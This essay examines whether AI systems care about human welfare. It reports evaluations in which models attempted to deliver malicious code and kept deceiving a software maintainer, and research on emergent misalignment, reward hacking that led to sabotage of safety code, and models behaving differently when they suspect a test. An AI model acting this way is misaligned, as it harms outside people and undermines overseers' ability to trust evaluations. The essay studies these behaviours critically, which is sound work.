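The replays all came from one incident, so AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a security challenge with a clearly defined target and a record of failed attempts to solve it. AISI counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it didn't, recorded the main reason it gave.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
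|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
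| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. With more skill or an easier target, it might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because about three-quarters of its runs hit the limit on how much text it could handle and ended early.

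These results don't suggest that moral concern grows with ability. The attack rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. It then fell sharply in Anthropic's later models, so greater ability doesn't necessarily make conduct worse. How developers train a model presumably matters more than its ability.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much to credit training for the improvement, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

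A model can also look worse because it suspects that something is fake. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the responses to its actions were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely for that reason. It was still breaking the rules of its task, but its 32% is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person.

AISI studied only security challenges. In other simulations, Anthropic found models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and coaching people to disclose confidential information, so the problem doesn't seem to be limited to security challenges.

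### Bad habits that spread

If training explains why some models behave better than others, it matters how far a trained disposition carries over to new situations. Some of the clearest evidence is about bad dispositions. In January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

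Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On the main set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The researchers had chosen main questions that tended to produce misaligned answers, and the rate was lower on a wider set.

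A control experiment used the same insecure code, but the user said it was for a computer security class. The model learned to write insecure code, but its other behaviour stayed normal, so the code itself did not cause the wider change. The original training seems to have affected the rest of the model's behaviour through what the examples implied about the character of an assistant that would secretly give someone bad code.

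Betley and colleagues deliberately wrote bad training examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers asked whether the same thing could happen by accident, when a model learns to cheat during ordinary training. They gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where they knew those tricks would work. As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more on tests for other kinds of misconduct. When they had it work on the code of an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, although nobody had trained it to sabotage anything.

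The researchers then gave the model the usual safety training, based on chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Mythos 5 showed a similar split between answering questions and carrying out a task. AISI suggests that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised differently to the two situations. The experiment shows that training can generalise this way, but not that this explains the split in Mythos 5.

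When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it cheated just as much, but the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. People who bluff at cards don't usually start lying to their families, because bluffing is part of the game and is little evidence of how honest they are. The instruction seems to have made cheating more like bluffing. The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers made cheating much more likely than usual by describing the tricks and choosing tasks where they worked.

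### Teaching reasons and drilling cases

Good training can also improve a model's behavior beyond the cases it was trained on, but apparently only some kinds of training do this. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Jon Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of improving older Claude models, and measured the models' own misconduct in fictional dilemmas. The most direct method, training a model on cases like those in the test, improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

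Another method was to train a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This training differed from the test because the person, rather than the model, had to make the decision, but the model's misconduct on the test still fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behaved well.

This is some of the best evidence that a model's moral judgment can affect its conduct, but it doesn't show that knowledge is enough. The models could presumably have given sensible advice before the training, just as Mythos 5 could say that its attack was harmful. Repeated training on advice and the reasons for it must have changed something else, perhaps how readily the models thought about morality when nobody asked them to. That would fit Anthropic's finding about the early thought of harm. But the score of about zero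 came from older models on one test of fictional dilemmas, so it doesn't show what a newer model would do after hours of failed attempts at a real task.

Arora and colleagues found more mixed results in smaller models, with 8 to 13 billion weights. They tried to bring out a value by instructing the model to express it, training it on comparisons, or doing both. Training for positive values made the models respond more safely to dangerous requests, but it also made them flatter users more.

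What some of these models learned is also uncertain. People who checked samples of the training answers for Arora and colleagues recognised the intended value about 77% of the time on average, but only 38% of the time for empathy, possibly because people expect every chatbot to sound empathetic. The main test of the models' values used 6,360 writing requests about political topics. It could show that a model wrote more about honesty, but not that it would be honest when a lie would help it finish a job.

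Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic about current methods. In a December 2026 statement of the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which one method generalized and another did not.

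Bad behaviour spreads more easily than good behaviour, but the difference is smaller than it seems, since Betley's model still gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time. The difference might arise because models seem to generalise from what their examples imply about the character who produced them. Secretly giving someone insecure code implies a good deal about that character, while repeatedly refusing a particular kind of request may imply only that such requests are forbidden. Advice with reasons implies more, because the same reasons apply elsewhere. This explanation is speculative, but it would account for why telling a model that cheating was allowed did so much to limit the damage.

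### Four explanations of the gap

The simplest explanation of Mythos 5's conduct is that it doesn't care at all. It knows that attacking people harms them, just as it knows the capital of France, and neither fact influences what it does. This explanation fits the 25 attacks out of 25. It fits Anthropic's early replays less well, because if harm had no weight, adding a thought about harm should have made no difference. A defender of the explanation could say that the thought reminded the model of what Anthropic forbids, which would also explain why a direct order was so effective. If so, the model's obedience protects people only where somebody has thought to give the order or train the rule.

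The model might instead have some concern for people that is **weak or tied to certain contexts**. In the formula from the discussion of care, score = T + w × W, where T is task success and W is the maintainer's welfare, even a constant concern could produce something like momentum. Suppose the attack lowers W by 10 points and w is 0.5, so the harm lowers the score by 5. Early on, dropping the attack lowers T by only 2 points because other approaches still look promising, so the model drops it. Later, when everything else has failed, dropping the attack would lower T by 20, so the model carries on. The model also has to notice the harm, which it often didn't.

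People, too, can know what is right and not act on it. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. It would be harsh to conclude that the hurried students cared about nobody. But the comparison is too generous to Mythos 5, which kept deceiving the maintainer over many steps, while the students only walked past the man.

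A third possibility is that the model was **playing a role**. A security challenge is like a story in which a hacker follows clues to a prize, and Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned as though an author had planted every detail. "Everything is a breadcrumb," it wrote about the maintainer's project. On this account, when someone asked about harm, the model answered as the helpful assistant instead of the hacker. Betley's results make this more plausible, since they suggest that training can bring out a character with different standards. This explanation is not very reassuring, because the maintainer would have suffered just the same, and many ordinary jobs might also bring out a character who puts results first.

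Finally, the model may have **believed that the situation was a test**. A model that thinks its target is simulated may attack because it expects to do no harm, but a model that thinks someone is checking its morals may behave better than usual.

The first belief was reasonable in some other incidents. Anthropic describes tests in which Claude believed it was in a simulation without internet access because its instructions said so, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Mythos 5 had less reason to believe this in the AISI replays, since its summary contained up to 16 clarifications. With all the clarifications in place, the researchers also asked it about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence hadn't changed. It may have believed this at the time, but the belief seems to have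 developed from what it was doing, so the belief can't fully explain why Mythos 5 started.

The second belief matters more for the newer models. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looks for it inside its models. An investigator examines signs of the model's internal state, and a judge scores how much awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. The score was high enough to count in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether these models would have behaved worse without that awareness, or by how much.

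More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model. The best explanation for Mythos 5 seems to be a weak concern that pursuing the task easily overrides, combined with reasoning that hides the conflict. This combination explains the early replays better than complete indifference does, and the clarifications better than an honest mistake does. But the evidence comes mostly from one incident, and a version of the first explanation in which the model only follows rules fits nearly as well.

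### Experiments that could separate them

Researchers could change one thing at a time in the replays and see whether the attack rate falls. The explanations lead to different predictions.

| Change to the replay | No care | Weak care | A role | Belief that the target is simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the harm much greater, for instance by having a hospital depend on the software | Little effect | Falls | Little effect | Little effect |
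| Present the same job as ordinary office work, with no contest or prize | Little effect | Little effect | Falls | Falls, if the contest prompted the belief |
| Weaken the model's internal representation of being in a simulation | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Falls |

In the earlier example with invented numbers, raising the harm from 10 points to 100 would make it count for 50, more than the 20 points the model would lose by stopping late. A model that cares only weakly should then stop, and one that doesn't care at all should go on.

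In the first experiment, even a model that only follows rules might stop when a hospital was at risk, because developers forbid grave harms more firmly than minor ones. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test a harm that no instruction or training example had covered, and that a model could recognise only by working out what would happen to the people involved.

The newer models need a different test, because they already behave well. Researchers could weaken the internal signs that a model thinks it is being tested, and see whether it behaves worse. They would have to check that this didn't simply make the model worse at everything. They could also look for misconduct in records of real, unstaged use. Even there, a model may think it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found statements to this effect in 0.76% of its internal traffic, and they therefore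 advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously even when the model says that nothing around it is real.

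## Does it matter that an AI does not care, if it behaves well?

Suppose a man called Daniel applies for help with his rent. The rules give applicants 30 days to send proof of their income. On the fourth day he has a stroke and spends the next five weeks in hospital, barely able to speak. His sister finds the paperwork and sends it on day 41, with a note explaining what happened. A computer program compares the dates and refuses the claim, although Daniel qualifies in every other respect. He falls behind with the rent and loses the only flat he could have used with a wheelchair.

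In this invented case, the program worked properly. It applied the deadline exactly as officials wrote it and gave Daniel's welfare no weight. It may also pay thousands of other people correctly and on time, and few of them would mind that it doesn't care about them.

### Good service without care

Most people with appendicitis would choose a cold surgeon with a 1% complication rate over a kind one with a 5% rate.

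Institutions also serve people without feeling anything. A pension office can pay someone every month for 30 years, and a clerk who dislikes pensioners has to pay them the same as a clerk who likes them. This makes pensioners much more secure than they would be if their income depended on a clerk's affection.

Rules can restrain an agent that doesn't care about human welfare. A taxi firm interested only in profit will maintain its cars' brakes if inspections are frequent and the fines are large. When AISI replayed Mythos 5's attack on a software project, an order not to attack stopped most of the attacks, but facts about the victim had stopped none.

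Some psychologists extend this argument to emotional support. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes the view that it matters whether people feel comforted and understood, not who or what comforts them. A machine is available at any hour and doesn't get tired of listening. People also feel more empathy for those they love than for strangers, whereas a machine might treat everyone alike.

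All this is convincing for routine services whose quality people can measure. The cold surgeon is the better choice because the patient knows the complication rates, and because appendicitis is much the same in most patients. It is harder to predict how an indifferent system will behave in situations unlike those people have tested.

### Cases that no rule foresaw

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that instructions can at best be proxies for moral reasons. A programmer who doesn't want a robot to make people suffer might tell it never to make anyone cry. The rule fails when a child needs a vaccination that will make them cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the robot will still be following a proxy and will eventually meet another case that the rule doesn't cover.

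The benefits office could likewise add an exception for people in hospital, but the next applicant might be a woman who has fled a violent husband and left her documents behind. An official who cared about applicants wouldn't need a separate exception to look for a way to help her, because they would understand that the deadline exists to keep claims moving, not to punish people who miss it. Respess (2026), in *Care Norms and Carebots*, makes a similar point about robots that look after people. Good carers improvise as a relationship changes, and he thinks robots' ability to do this is limited at best.

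This argument is about what the official notices and does, so it doesn't show that a reliable system has to feel anything. A machine with functional care would also look for a way to help Daniel. Véliz's claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently, is now too strong, because a language model can read the sister's note and explain why it matters. But Mythos 5 carried on with its attack even though it could explain why the attack was harmful, so a good explanation isn't enough to show that a model will handle unforeseen cases well.

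Caring people make mistakes too. An official might be moved by the sister's well-written note and overlook an applicant who has no sister. Another might believe a charming liar, or spend more time on applicants from his own town. These errors tend to fall on the same people. A strict rule protects applicants whom officials don't warm to.

Invented numbers show how much this reply achieves. Suppose that 50 out of 10,000 claims are like Daniel's, where following the rule gives a terrible result. The program gets all 50 wrong but makes mistakes in only 0.1% of ordinary claims. Officials get 10 of the 50 wrong and make mistakes in 2% of ordinary claims. A third arrangement lets the program approve claims but sends the 2,000 it would refuse, including the 50, to an official.

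| Who decides | Mistakes in ordinary claims | Mistakes in cases like Daniel's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Officials | 199 | 10 | 209 |
| The program approves, officials review refusals | 47 | 10 | 57 |

The program makes far fewer mistakes than the officials, but more of the kind that make someone lose their home, as in Daniel's case. An ordinary mistake may delay a payment by a week. If losing a home is more than about five times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the officials do less harm than the program. The mixed arrangement does less harm than the officials alone however bad losing a home is, and less than the program alone as long as losing a home is at least as bad as an ordinary mistake.

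The result depends on the officials reading the refusals carefully. If they have two minutes for each and approve whatever the program recommends, they will miss most of the 50. So reliability is a good reason to combine rules with judgment that responds to people's welfare, rather than to replace the rules with officials' sympathy.

### The same words from a person and a machine

The office might add a sentence of sympathy to Daniel's refusal. The sentence might comfort him a little if an official wrote it after reading his sister's note, but he may find it insulting if a program adds it to every refusal.

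Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether it matters who people think wrote an empathic reply, in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and received a reply. The researchers told some that another participant wrote it and others that an AI did, but an AI wrote every reply. Across the studies, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them.

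The effect was moderate, at 0.34 standard deviations in the first study, which had 725 participants (Zhao, 2025, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*). At that size, if we picked one person from each group at random, the one who believed in a human author would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Zhao repeated the study with a different model and 272 participants, and found a slightly larger effect of 0.47 standard deviations.

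According to *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, labelling a reply as human or AI mattered when the reply expressed shared feelings or concern, but hardly mattered when it showed only an understanding of the person's feelings. Many participants preferred to wait for a human reply even when they could have had an AI's immediately. Some chose to wait for a person who would only read what they had written and not reply.

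Labels don't always have this effect. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice for someone whose relationship was in trouble. People had written half of the advice and GPT-4 the other half, but the labels didn't depend on the real author. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the labels had no significant effect. In the second, with 500 participants and more prominent labels, advice labelled as human scored 0.26 standard deviations higher for quality and 0.21 higher for sharing the person's emotions. The real author had a larger effect, as participants rated GPT-4's advice about half a standard deviation higher for quality than the human advice, whatever the label.

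Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found something similar. Their 556 participants rated an AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained volunteers from a crisis helpline, even when they knew which replies came from the AI. In both sets of experiments, participants judged replies meant for somebody else, whereas Rubin's participants read replies about their own lives. People probably mind more whether anyone cares when they are the ones in trouble.

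Wenger and colleagues let people choose between a reply from a human and one from an AI, and always told them truthfully who had written it. In four studies with between 148 and 196 participants each, people chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard. In two of the studies, about a quarter of the participants chose the AI most of the time. The people who wrote the human replies were strangers to the participants, so the results don't show how an AI compares with a friend.

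One possible reason people prefer human empathy is that it takes time and energy, so receiving it shows them that they matter to someone. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* discusses this explanation. It is plausible, but Wenger's participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had.

#### Believing that someone cares

In Rubin's experiments, the replies in both groups came from no one who cared about the participants. Those who felt better because of the human label were relying on a false belief, so the experiments measure the value of believing that someone cares. If nothing else mattered, the best policy would be for companies to lie about who was writing. Most people would object to this, and not only because they might find out. They also want someone to actually care about them, and rating a single message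 cannot measure whether anyone does.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a University of British Columbia study of 296 students in their first term. Every day for two weeks, one group texted another new student they didn't know, a second chatted with a supportive chatbot, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the students did and left people in a less negative mood than the journal did. But only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's users missed the chance to care for someone in return. They may also have missed the chance to make a friend on campus.

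*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a larger experiment with a more worrying result. Half of 12,365 French adults had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the other half carried on with their normal lives. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but they became lonelier than the other half and spent less time with friends and family. The study can't show that the chatbots' lack of care was to blame, because any pleasant activity that kept people at home might have had the same effect.

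Daniel would surely rather have the flat than a sincere letter, and applicants who get their money may never wonder who approved it. The relationship matters much more with a chatbot that people use for company than with a program that checks dates. But some participants waited just so that a person would read their words, which suggests that Daniel and his sister might also mind that nobody read the note.

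### What the language of care can hide

In the comment *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* (University of Oxford, July 2026), Green objects that AI companies that speak of care are borrowing moral authority from people who look after others.

Green's first worry is "care-washing", in which a company sounds concerned about its users while serving itself. Warm language can hide the company's interest in keeping people talking to a chatbot even as they become dependent on it, and its collection of data about how they move, speak and behave. In a care home, such data records people at their most vulnerable, and they may have no real way to refuse. A longer version from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI adds that caring for people often means discouraging them from using a system. One useful test of a company's sincerity may therefore be whether its chatbot tells a lonely user to ring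 a friend, even though that user would then spend less time with the chatbot.

Green also fears that people will come to expect less of care. If they accept that a machine can care, a council may find it easier to replace a care worker's visit with a chatbot conversation. She says that care is a relationship and that no technology can replicate it. She offers little argument for this, and people who regard care as a way of functioning would disagree. But her warning doesn't depend on it, because even if some machine could care, a company's claim that its product cares would not be evidence that it does.

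Green's last concern is for carers, who are disproportionately women and have long had too little support. If governments treat AI as a solution to every shortage, they might give carers even less. She accepts that the companies' language could draw attention to the value of caring, and that AI can help carers if its makers design it mainly for the people who use it. She wants minimum standards and outside oversight, both centred on carers.

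The companies' language has some value because critics can hold them to it. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing, so critics can demand more of the company than if it had promised only a popular product. But a promise does little good unless someone outside the company can check whether it has been kept. In Daniel's case, the sentence of sympathy might conceal that the office had dismissed everyone who used to read the notes.

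### Who answers for the refusal?

Daniel's sister will want somebody to explain the decision and put it right. If an official had ignored her note, she could blame that person, who might feel ashamed, apologise and read the next note more carefully. She can't blame the program in the same way. Its managers could change it, but it would not care that she was angry or feel any remorse.

Véliz thinks algorithms cannot be moral agents because they feel nothing. She compares them to "moral zombies", imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no feelings. A moral agent has to be accountable, which means recognising other people's claims and being open to blame for ignoring them. The "values" of a machine that feels nothing would only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. Locking a robot in a cell wouldn't punish it, because it wouldn't value its freedom.

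Semler disputes Véliz's claim that moral understanding requires feeling, and may be right. But the point about punishment doesn't depend on that claim. A machine might understand why the refusal was wrong and still have nothing to lose. One purpose of blame is to improve behavior, and a machine could respond to criticism by behaving better. Another is to make wrongdoers face what they have done, which seems impossible for something that can't mind having done it. Nerantzi would add that anyone who excuses machines for lacking moral emotions should be ready to excuse psychopaths too.

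The usual reply is that responsibility can rest with the people who design and use the system. Véliz agrees that when an algorithm does harm, we should look to those who designed, commissioned and installed it, and those who were supposed to supervise it. One of her main reasons for denying that algorithms are moral agents is that calling them responsible would let these people escape blame. The disagreement is therefore over whether there will always be someone suitable to blame.

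Some writers fear that there won't be anyone to hold to account. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* calls this absence a responsibility gap, and doubts that AI creates such gaps. It distinguishes them from cases where several people make mistakes and it is hard to tell who is responsible for what. Daniel's case is this more ordinary kind. Legislators set a deadline without exceptions, a programmer turned it into code, and a manager let refusals go out without anybody reading the notes. The manager seems most at fault, because anyone running such an office should expect some applicants to fall ill.

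A gap in responsibility is more likely when a system learns to do something that nobody chose or could reasonably have expected. Even then, an organisation can accept responsibility in advance as a condition of using the system, much as an employer can be liable for an employee's mistakes. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* similarly holds that a responsible professional must remain identifiable whenever medical advice requires clinical judgment. But naming an official is not enough if that person can't change the system's decisions, because they would just be taking the blame for them.

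Some decisions also have no right answer for a program to find. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, gives the example of someone choosing between careers in accounting and music. Neither seems better overall. They aren't equally good either, because an extra $500 a year for accounting would break a tie, but it might not make accounting the better choice. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". Kozlovski concludes that the person has to commit to one kind of life, and that letting an algorithm choose would take away their chance to do so.

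A council might face such a choice if both Daniel and a mother with two small children needed its last suitable flat. A program could easily pick one of them, but the losing family could fairly ask who had decided that their need mattered less, and "the program" would be no answer. If the council voted on an order of priority beforehand and let the program apply it, the commitment would be the council's and voters could hold it to account, but the council can do this only for conflicts it has thought of.

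In Daniel's case, the office could keep using the program to compare dates, even though it doesn't care about anyone, and give one official the time to read the notes and the power to reopen refusals. His sister could then write to that official, who would have to answer her.
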